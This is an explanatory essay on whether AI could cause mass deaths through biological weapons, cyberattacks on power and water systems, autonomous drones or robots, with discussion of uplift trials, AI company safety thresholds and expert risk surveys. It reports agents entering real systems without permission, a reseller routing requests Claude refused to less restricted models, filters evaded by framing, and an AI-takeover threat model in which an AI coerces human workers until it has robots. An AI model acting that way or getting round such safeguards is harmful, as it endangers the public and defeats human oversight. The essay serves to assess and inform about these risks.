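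History suggests that intent matters a great deal. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history is still the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that a government scientist who worked on anthrax sent them, though he died before any trial.

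How hard it is to get the materials depends partly on companies that sell custom DNA. They can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, but in early 2026 no American law required them to. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. In a test that Anthropic used for its Claude Opus 4.6 model, AI models produced some designs that got past screening and some that would work in the laboratory, but no model could reliably produce designs that did both.

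### Money and scientists were not enough for Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of followers, including trained scientists, and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In the early 1990s it tried several times to attack people with biological agents, but these attacks caused no known deaths. In one attempt, members sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo, but they had grown a harmless strain that vets use to vaccinate animals.

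The cult was more successful with sarin, a nerve agent, which it used to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. In March 1995, members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50, according to Transformer. A more effective release could have killed hundreds, or perhaps thousands.

People who doubt that AI will help terrorists point out that Aum Shinrikyo had money, staff and years to work, and its biological weapons still failed. People who worry about AI reply that a knowledgeable adviser might have caught some of the cult's mistakes. Both readings are reasonable, but a chatbot couldn't have fixed the cult's haste. Aum rushed to make the sarin for the subway attack because it expected a police raid, and the result was impure.

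### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the skill barrier directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet only. Each participant worked alone in a real laboratory near Boston for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

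The work was a harmless stand-in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the five tasks formed the core series: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that can't cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try as often as they liked. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the filters that normally block dangerous biology were switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

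Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates for growing cells narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but met it among people who had attended at least 35 sessions.

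So few people finished that the main result is hard to interpret. The researchers had planned the trial expecting 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the internet group to complete the sequence. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

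Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. People with AI also tended to get further. More of them than of the people without AI reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

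The trial still provides some evidence against large effects. Righetti's more dangerous scenario assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a fairly complex virus. In the trial, a rough 95% range for the difference between the two groups runs from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. Mid-2025 models therefore probably didn't help beginners that much within eight weeks, even with easier tasks.

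### Hands or answers?

The trial's implications for newer models depend on why AI helped so little. A model that knows more biology won't help beginners much if they failed because their hands were clumsy and they couldn't recognise healthy cells, but better models could make a large difference if the beginners failed because the models gave them bad advice.

There is evidence for both explanations. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show how to do something, and those who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. But the models also often recommended the wrong DNA pieces and supplies. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, as saying that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Researchers at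 RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, later read the participants' conversations with the models and also found frequent mistakes. According to Homeland Security Newswire, they concluded that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier.

The models of 2026 make fewer mistakes of this kind, which is a reason to expect them to help more. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has questions about why difficult experiments have gone wrong. Virologists scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own fields. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, according to TIME's April 2025 article *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. The latest models score between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times.

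But o3 was one of the models that trial participants could use. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, published a trial author's reflections on this gap. The model had beaten 94% of virologists on the test, but it still didn't enable beginners to make a virus. We therefore can't infer from a test score of 60% how many beginners would now succeed.

People also fail to use much of a model's ability. In a study by Scale Labs, Scale AI's research division, beginners with AI beat trained experts on several written biology tests. On the virology test they averaged 28%, about half of what the best models score alone, although those models may be newer than the ones the beginners used. A beginner may not know what to ask or when to doubt the answer. An AI agent that plans the work and requests photographs at each step might help beginners use more of the model's ability, so AI progress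 could matter even if models' knowledge of biology didn't improve.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for newer models. Their trial was easier than a real attack, in which a terrorist would have to find a laboratory, buy the supplies, complete every step in sequence and avoid the police. The trial may well underestimate how much today's models help and overestimate how many beginners would succeed at a real attack.

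### The sceptics' argument and trained attackers

Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) argue that learning to handle a pathogen is a greater barrier than getting hold of one. Living organisms evolve and react to how people handle them, so developers of biological weapons have needed long periods of trial and error. If developing these weapons were easy, they write, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded. They wrote about the much weaker models of 2024, but their argument is more about biology than AI.

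Olvera makes a newer version of this argument in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*. She accepts that AI helps with research and planning, but argues that most of the difficult steps are physical and that an attacker has to succeed at all of them. As in the long takeover scenarios, the chances multiply, so an attacker with a 50% chance at each of seven steps has less than a 1% chance of completing them all.

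If AI made two of the seven steps certain, the chance of completing them all would rise to only about 3%. But if AI raised the chance at every step from 50% to 70%, the overall chance would be about 8%, ten times as high as without AI. The argument therefore depends on whether AI helps a lot with a few steps or a little with nearly all of them. The trial slightly supports the second possibility, because people with AI got further at almost every stage. The calculation also ignores second attempts, which the beginners in the trial could make freely and a real attacker might make at some risk.

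Many biosecurity specialists worry more about people with training than about beginners. A trained virologist has the manual skills and can recognise many wrong answers, so a model needs to supply only the missing knowledge, such as facts from a neighbouring field. Transformer reports that in exercises at Google and Anthropic, models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices. Jasper Götting of SecureBio also doubts that practical knowledge is as hard to write down as people think. He argues that it seems impossible partly because people need years of experience to keep so many small facts in mind, whereas a language model can do so without that experience.

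AI models sometimes alarm the experts who test them. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, described a chatbot that volunteered parts of an attack plan he hadn't thought to ask about. He found its "deviousness and cunning" chilling, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and didn't enable real-world harm. Neither his account nor their reply measures uplift, because an answer can frighten an expert without helping anyone carry out an attack, and public information can still be useful if a model finds it in seconds and explains it.

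The argument about trained people is the stronger case for concern, but it has limited experimental support. Published laboratory trials with people have mostly been small or short, and Hong and colleagues tested only beginners. Its proponents also have to explain why so many trained people have done so little harm so far. If nearly all of them have no desire to attack anyone, doubling their ability won't change much, except in the very rare case of a trained person who does.

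AI can help to design new viruses as well as explain what is already known. Specialised design tools work on genes and proteins instead of ordinary language. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used such tools to write complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses that kill bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These viruses don't infect people, and skilled scientists had to build and test them. Most of these design tools are freely available and have no safeguards, so the filters on a commercial chatbot don't affect them.

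### What "CB-1" means

Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage (*CB Threat Models*). The second, CB-2, concerns novel weapons.

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it would treat Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, but not CB-2. It later applied the same protections to Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*. Anthropic was less comfortable placing the more powerful Mythos 5 below CB-2, because it thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic releases its most capable model in two forms, and its *System Card* (2026) explains that the form for general use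 has extra safeguards against dangerous biology.

The label "not CB-2" offers limited reassurance because the threshold is very high. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that in 2026 Anthropic changed its description of the threshold from helping moderately resourced teams with expert support to being able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that made a capable team much faster without replacing its best scientist might have met the old threshold and could fall below the new one.

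The CB-1 label means that Anthropic treats a model as dangerous, not that anyone has seen graduates build weapons with it. In 2025, the company gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out significant uplift, according to a summary of the model's *System card*. OpenAI was similarly cautious in December 2025, when it described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm.

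It can make sense to add safeguards even when the danger is unlikely. Roughly, a company should add them if:

probability that the model is dangerous × harm the safeguards would prevent > cost of the safeguards

If the harm would be 1,000 times as large as the cost of acting, the company should act whenever the probability of harm is above 0.1%. Someone who sees only the decision can't tell whether the company thinks the probability is 1% or 90%. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with similar people who don't, as the trial did.

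The safeguards can also hinder researchers working on vaccines and drugs, who far outnumber terrorists.

### Misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report

AI companies can also look for misuse in their own records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. They were in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, and had disguised their location or used illicit resellers. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. The same research could benefit medicine, and The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* notes that the company couldn't tell whether the work was legitimate.

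The amount of help varied. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about making an animal virus better adapted to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked this topic on its stronger models, so the researcher had to use the weakest ones, and Anthropic judged that those models gave mostly clerical help. In another case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for a reseller's customer on how certain viruses evade the immune system. The filters didn't stop it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two projects on toxins also went largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed its filters mainly to keep beginners away from known weapons.

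A month-long search of activity linked to hostile states found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic concludes that its cases are evidence of persistent attempts by researchers linked to such states to get around its controls, and "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". That seems a fair reading. The cases show that trained people want to use these models for sensitive work, which the trial with beginners couldn't show. We can't tell from them how much faster or better the work became, because nobody observed the same scientists working without Claude. We also can't tell how common such cases are, because Anthropic chose its most notable ones.

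None of the five cases involved an AI acting on its own initiative, as the AIs in *AI 2027* and the Sable story do when they decide to make a pathogen. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that any AI agent has started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen.

Any single company's safeguards have limits. In the report's most worrying example, the developer of a reseller platform built a system that sent requests Claude would refuse to more permissive models from other companies. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Filters on the best models can still force people to use worse ones, as they did with the researcher studying the animal virus, but that protection will weaken as the less restricted models improve.

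## Could AI cause mass deaths through hacked infrastructure, drones or robots?

Unlike a virus, which multiplies in each person it infects, most attack drones can be used only once, and a blackout ends when engineers restore the power. Someone who wants to kill a million people with machines must therefore keep supplying more of them or keep preventing repairs. AI already does some of this work well, especially the hacking, but the rest still takes equipment, supplies and staff on a scale that probably only a large state could manage.

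### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself. The network has about 20 computers in four separate parts. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to fully controlling it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first time a model completed the whole attack. AISI published further results in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and in July, with its American counterpart, CAISI, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

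| Model | Reported in 2026 | Result over ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 steps on average, never all 32 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April | 22 steps on average, all 32 in three attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | May | All 32 steps in three attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May | All 32 steps in six attempts |
| GLM-5.2 | July | 11 steps on average, never all 32 |
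| Kimi K3 | July | 17 steps on average, all 32 in one attempt |
| Best American models | July | 28.5 steps on average, all 32 in six or seven attempts |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that such models are four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, so defenders have only a few months to prepare before attackers can get similar abilities without safeguards. An attempt at the simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

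The simulation is much easier than a real attack on a well-run company. The models start with access to the network, and the designers have left a route through it. The network has no defenders or security software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests now need active defenders because simpler tests are no longer hard enough for the models.

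The Last Ones also contains no industrial equipment. A second AISI simulation, "Cooling Tower", does include industrial control systems. The early version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the simulation's ordinary computers and never reached those systems, but the later version completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. These results make one finding of the International AI Safety Report 2026 partly out of date. According to TechInformed, the report found that AI could not reliably carry out long attacks without human help, which was a fair summary when it appeared.

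AI agents have also entered real systems without permission. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed one of several such incidents that year, in which agents in a test took sustained action against real people and organisations.

### From office computers to machinery

Breaking into a water company's office computers doesn't stop its pumps. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that most attacks on machinery fail because the attackers don't understand it. One intruder destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system at an Israeli food company, which required some knowledge of refrigeration. But malware aimed at Israeli water plants deleted itself because of a programming error, and its developers had never finished the part meant to do the damage.

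AI could give hackers the knowledge of industrial equipment that they lack. Someone who broke into the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, was looking for data to steal until Claude identified a gateway to the industrial equipment and explained why it mattered. The attempt to get through the gateway failed because the utility had good passwords.

*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a larger test by Frenos, a security company that sells protection against such attacks. Three of the ten models produced workable plans for attacking industrial systems in about 90% of attempts, while the best open-weight model did so in 36%. Frenos had given the models information about their targets, and *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* (Yeni Şafak) adds that the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they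 didn't have. The results are decent evidence that AI can help plan attacks, but they don't show whether the plans would work.

An attack on one plant is far from a national disaster. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the research institute GovAI, estimates that an attack would have to cut power to around 100 million people for about a week to cause $100 billion of damage. That would be roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a power grid so far. GovAI found no single technical obstacle to such an attack, and the main limit seems to be the ability to run an operation of that size.

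In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), a RAND paper, Sulmeyer similarly argues that a shortage of experts has been the main limit on the scale of cyberattacks, and that AI agents could relieve this shortage. If he is right, past attacks are a poor guide to how large future ones could be. But he also names other limits, including the difficulty of predicting an attack's effects. More agents may not help much with that, since attackers can't rehearse on the real grid without revealing their plan.

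Even a successful attack on the US grid would probably stay regional, because the country has thousands of electricity companies and no single switch, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* (2026), a Greek summary of Axios' interviews with more than 50 leaders in government, business and AI. An attack could spread further if many companies used the same vulnerable software. The investment firm Bridgewater told its clients that it was planning for a one-in-three chance of an attack that destabilises the economy within a year, though such an attack might not kill many people.

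### How many people die in a blackout?

In December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. They targeted the substations that lower the voltage before electricity reaches homes and businesses, according to CFR, an American foreign policy institute. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. A year later, a second attack cut off part of Kyiv for about an hour. Russian missiles and drones have since done far more damage to Ukraine's grid than the hackers did.

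Nobody is known to have died in either of these blackouts, so evidence on deaths must come from blackouts with other causes. In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas froze gas equipment and power stations just as people needed more heating. The grid's operator cut power to millions of homes to prevent a total collapse, which it later said had been less than five minutes away.

| Blackout | People affected | Duration | Deaths |
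|---|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, 2015 | About 225,000 customers | One to six hours | None known |
| Kyiv, 2016 | About a fifth of the city's electricity use | About an hour | None known |
| Texas, 2021 | Roughly 18 million | 42 hours on average | 246 officially; about 700 by one estimate |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | Nearly all 3.3 million residents | Weeks to 11 months | About 3,000 |

The deaths in Texas include some that the cold would have caused anyway, and those in Puerto Rico include all the effects of Hurricane Maria. Even so, the Texas figures allow a rough estimate for GovAI's scenario of 100 million people without power for a week (168 hours). If deaths rise in proportion to the number of people and the length of the blackout:

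246 to 700 deaths × (100 ÷ 18) × (168 ÷ 42) ≈ 5,500 to 15,600 deaths

This would be one of the worst disasters in American history, but the death toll would be around a hundred times smaller than a million. The proportional assumption may well be too optimistic, because hospitals run out of generator fuel and water stops flowing as a blackout goes on. Puerto Rico, where about 0.09% of the population died, is a better guide to a long blackout. The same share of the American population would be about 300,000 people. But Puerto Rico received food, fuel and engineers from the mainland, and a country that had lost power everywhere would have much less help.

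Some people have given far higher figures. In 2008, William Graham, who chaired a US commission on electromagnetic pulse attacks, was asked in Congress about a novel in which 90% of Americans die within a year of losing power. He thought this was about right, because the country could support only about 30 million people as a basically rural economy. His reasoning assumes that the power stays off and nobody improvises, so the risk depends mainly on whether an attacker could prevent repairs for months across a whole continent. Destroying large transformers would help, since replacements can take years to arrive, but the attacker would have to damage hundreds of them in widely separated places.

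Cyberattacks on hospitals can kill patients without causing a blackout. Researchers estimated that between 2016 and 2021, ransomware attacks on American hospitals led to the deaths of 42 to 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for elderly and disabled people. The estimate doesn't include other patients. AI could make such attacks much more common, but they would have to become thousands of times more deadly to kill a million people.

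### What drones do by themselves in Ukraine

Both Russia and Ukraine use drones that can lock onto a target with a camera and image-recognition software, according to *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026). A pilot usually flies the drone towards the front and chooses a target. The software then steers the last few hundred metres autonomously, so the drone can still hit the target if jamming cuts the radio link.

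Guidance software can greatly affect how often drones hit their targets. Researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI in Washington, reported that autonomous guidance could raise the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. These figures come largely from manufacturers and soldiers, and conditions vary a lot.

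Drones have also begun to work together. By September 2025, Ukrainian forces had used software from a company called Swarmer in more than 100 operations, typically with three drones that decided among themselves when to strike. The software let three people run an operation that would otherwise have needed nine. Lee also reports that developers in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of kamikaze drones and loaded it onto real hardware for simulations, before Anthropic banned their accounts.

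The United States and Britain require appropriate human oversight of autonomous weapons, but no treaty specifically bans them. In August 2026, the heads of the United Nations and the Red Cross asked governments to start negotiating one.

### What a million deaths by drone would take

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that autonomy could turn small drones into weapons of mass destruction. A person can fly only one or two drones at a time, so flying a million would take at least half a million pilots. If each drone finds its own victims, a few people could launch them all. Russell pointed out that a shipping container could hold a million very small ones.

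Suppose 30% of drones reach a person and each of those kills one. A million deaths would then need:

1,000,000 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.3 million drones

A large state could produce enough drones for a mass attack. Ukraine made more than two million drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. A terrorist group would find this much harder, since even Ukraine relies on hundreds of manufacturers and still depends on China for many of the motors, batteries and magnets.

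Range is a bigger obstacle. Small attack drones typically fly 10–25 kilometres, so someone has to bring them close to the victims. At about three kilograms each, including explosives, 3.3 million drones would weigh 10,000 tonnes and fill around 500 large lorries. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in lorries and attacked several air bases. Preparing the attack took a professional intelligence service about eighteen months. The tiny drones that Russell describes would take up far less room, but they can fly for only minutes, so they would have to be launched even closer to the victims.

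Long-range drones avoid this problem, but they are larger and more expensive, and defenders can shoot many of them down. Russia launched more than 50,000 of them at Ukraine in 2025, including decoys. United Nations monitors verified about 2,500 civilian deaths in Ukraine that year from all weapons. Russia often aimed at power stations and factories, so a campaign aimed only at people would be deadlier. Even if it killed ten times as many people, the death toll would be far below a million.

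Launching all 3.3 million drones would take relatively few people. If each crew of three launched 15 drones a day, about 2,200 crews, or fewer than 7,000 people, could launch them all in a hundred days. Rwanda's killers murdered at least half a million people in the same length of time, many of them with machetes, so a government with enough willing followers doesn't need autonomous drones for a massacre. Human crews matter more as a safeguard than as a limit on numbers, because some members might warn the victims or refuse to take part. Fully autonomous drones would remove that safeguard.

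### How many robots are there?

According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024. Most are arms fixed to the floor that repeat a few movements, so they can kill only people within their reach.

General-purpose robots are still rare. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers, mostly in China, shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and manufacturers planned to make many more in 2026. In one of the better-documented trials, robots from the company Figure loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding over about eleven months at a BMW factory in South Carolina. The work was useful but limited to one task in a place designed for it. When the company 1X began selling a household robot in October 2025, it planned to have human operators guide the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned.

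If someone took over all 13,000 robots, each would have to kill an average of 77 people to cause a million deaths. Most would need charging within hours, and their owners could lock them in. Robot armies in films are far larger and made up of far more capable machines.

Hacked cars are probably more dangerous than hacked humanoid robots because there are so many of them and they already move fast among people. In 2015, two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it, and the manufacturer then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Suppose malicious code reached five million cars that ran the same software. If a tenth were on the road and one in ten of those had a fatal crash, about 50,000 people would die. The attack would work well only once, because people would then stop driving those cars.

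### Would an AI need bodies of its own?

An AI that controlled money, communications and surveillance could pay or threaten people to do the physical work of holding power, such as guarding data centres, mending power lines and arresting rebels. This answers the objection that software couldn't hold power because there are nowhere near enough robots to do that work. Human rulers depend on other people to do it too. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees in a country of 16 million, and most of them never needed to see the head of state. Many of the people working for an AI might not know who their employer was.

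An AI wouldn't need its own robots to rule over people, but it would have to prevent those people from acting together. Dictatorships have often fallen when soldiers stopped obeying, and an AI that relied on human guards would have the same weakness. It would also rely on human technicians, who could shut it down without an armed revolt by turning off the power.

An AI would need robots to survive without people, which is why the AIs in *AI 2027* and the Sable story wait for them. Computer chips and transformers eventually fail, and making new ones takes mines, refineries, chemical plants, factories and transport. Suppose a minimal version of this economy needs ten million workers and one robot can do the work of one person. If robot production doubled every year from 13,000 in 2025, the total built would reach ten million during 2034, or during 2030 if production quadrupled every year. Today's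 robots also can't do most of these jobs.

Ten million robots may be far more than an AI would need, though. After killing everyone, it would inherit all the world's solar panels, warehouses and spare chips, and would have no people to feed. A few tens of thousands of capable robots might keep one data centre running for years while they built more robots. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that a superintelligence might build molecular machines instead of humanoid robots, but nobody has shown that such machines could do the robots' work.

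Until it has enough robots, the AI depends on human workers, who could refuse to cooperate if they realised that they should. Robot factories are large and easy to see, but in *AI 2027* governments themselves build them because they fear each other.

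## How do experts rank the two routes?

AI specialists who estimated the chance of a catastrophe put weapons and cyberattacks well above false information. A broader group that scored the likely impact of global risks over the next two years put misinformation second and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons near the bottom. The two groups may disagree less than they appear to, because they answered different questions.

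### 272 experts and 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, they see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed them all. Nearly half worked at universities and about 4% at leading AI companies.

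For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumes nobody adds new protections specific to AI, while "pragmatic mitigations" assumes governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts. All 272 experts could also name up to three risks that concerned them most.

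| Risk | Experts in the field | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Named as a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 5–10% | 21.6% or less |
| Disinformation and influence | 96 | Above 5% | 5–10% | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 112 | Above 5% | 5–10% | 21.6% |

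The paper's table gives exact probabilities for only the five most severe risks, which don't include deliberate disinformation or loss of consensus reality, so the ranges above follow from other results. With mitigations, all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and none of the three information risks was among the five that stayed above 10%. "Dangerous capabilities" belongs to both routes because its definition includes persuasion and deception as well as weapons design and hacking.

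On average severity, weapons and cyberattacks scored 3.49 out of 5 and false information 3.44. The averages can be this close because false information may have more of its probability at the level just below catastrophe. In this example, the top row and the averages come from the study, and the rest is invented:

| Level | Score | Weapons and cyberattacks | False information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 5 | 21% | 12.8% |
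| Severe | 4 | 30% | 38% |
| Substantial | 3 | 30% | 32% |
| Minor | 2 | 15% | 15% |
| Negligible | 1 | 4% | 2.2% |
| Average score | | 3.49 | 3.44 |

Each step up the scale adds one point but represents roughly a hundredfold increase in financial losses. The average therefore gives too little weight to the rare disasters that matter most here, so the chances of catastrophe are a better guide.

The 95% ranges for those chances are 15.1–27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks and 8.9–18.1% for false information. If we treat the two groups of experts as separate, the gap of about 8 percentage points could plausibly be from under 1 to about 16. These ranges reflect how much the experts differed, and the experts could all be wrong in the same direction.

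### Why 12.8% is not the chance of a million deaths

A harm reaches the catastrophic level if it causes a million deaths, $100 billion of financial loss or severe damage to institutions. One of the scale's examples is a "global breakdown of truth and trust".

The experts' comments suggest that many of them considered economic and political effects when making these judgements. One cited the cost of scams and suggested that a single viral post about a country's trade balance could lead to tariffs worth trillions of dollars. Another, writing about loss of consensus reality, mentioned trade wars and the war in Ukraine as well as deaths from Covid. A more sceptical expert thought that people already absorb so much false information from television and other sources that "the extra misinformation harm actually has a ceiling".

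To get the number we want, we would need to know how often these catastrophes involve mass death:

chance of a million deaths = chance of catastrophic harm × share of catastrophic outcomes that kill a million people

The study didn't include a question about what share of these catastrophes would kill a million people. If it were one in ten for false information and one in two for weapons and cyberattacks, the chances of a million deaths would be about 1.3% and 10.5%. The second is eight times the first, although the published percentages differ by a factor of only 1.6. But the share for weapons and cyberattacks could also be low, since a cyberattack on a power grid could cost $100 billion and kill thousands of people rather than a million.

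The financial threshold may be the easiest to reach. Saeri and colleagues set it at $10 billion but raised it after pilot testing because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

### How the categories affect the ranking

The "false information" category covers falsehoods that AI systems produce or spread inadvertently, such as a chatbot's wrong medical advice. Propaganda campaigns belong under "disinformation and influence", along with surveillance and censorship, and the use of cloned voices to steal money belongs under fraud. So the 12.8% figure for false information covers only part of the information route.

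The physical route is split into fewer categories, with pathogens, nuclear weapons, autonomous drones and malicious code all under "weapons and cyberattacks". This grouping could affect which risk ranks first among experts' top concerns. Between 22.1% and 43.7% of experts named disinformation or loss of consensus reality, depending on how many named both. A single category for the information route might therefore have ranked above weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% named. Pathogens and hacking might also have ranked lower as separate categories.

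Experts gave probabilities only for risks they said they knew about, so different people rated each risk. People who study a danger may be unusually worried about it, which could raise some estimates more than others. But this worry can't fully explain why weapons and cyberattacks ranked high, because that category also came first when everyone could choose from the whole list.

The probabilities look high when we put them together. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least:

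1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of reading, because catastrophes are probably correlated and they didn't ask about the combined chance. They describe the percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not measured frequencies. The order of the risks is probably more informative than the exact numbers, although a different set of categories could change the order too.

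### Why business and government leaders worry about misinformation

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, published in January 2026, draws on a much broader group. Of its 1,302 respondents, 38% worked in business and 24% in universities. In August and September 2025, 1,105 of them scored the severity of at least one of 33 global risks on a scale from 1 to 7. The survey counted misinformation whether or not AI had produced it.

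| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Armed conflict involving states | 5 | 12 |
| Cyber insecurity | 6 | 8 |
| Disruptions to critical infrastructure | 22 | 23 |
| Infectious diseases | 27 | 22 |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28 | 20 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |

The survey asked for the "likely impact" of each risk, so respondents probably gave low scores to disasters they didn't expect to happen. Inflation came 21st over two years, seven places above biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, though few people can think that rising prices would do more damage than a nuclear war.

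That wording favours common harms over rare ones. Suppose one risk has a 90% chance of killing 10,000 people, and another has a 2% chance of killing 10 million. Someone who pictures the most likely outcome will worry more about the first, because the second will probably kill nobody. But the average number of deaths is 9,000 for the first and 200,000 for the second. Experts could therefore rank misinformation high even if weapons posed a much greater danger of mass death.

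The rankings also depend on the time horizon. Misinformation ranks 26 places above biological, chemical and nuclear weapons over two years, but only 16 places above them over ten. Respondents under 30 ranked these weapons tenth over ten years, though only 139 of them took part. AI itself ranks much higher over ten years than over two, which is harder to interpret. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents see AI's harms as distant, or count the near-term ones under other risks such as misinformation and armed conflict.

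A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern. Of those asked, 86% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The figure was 79% for manipulation of public opinion and 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses. These percentages measure how many researchers were concerned, not how likely they thought a catastrophe was or how many deaths they had in mind.

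### Forecasts that count deaths

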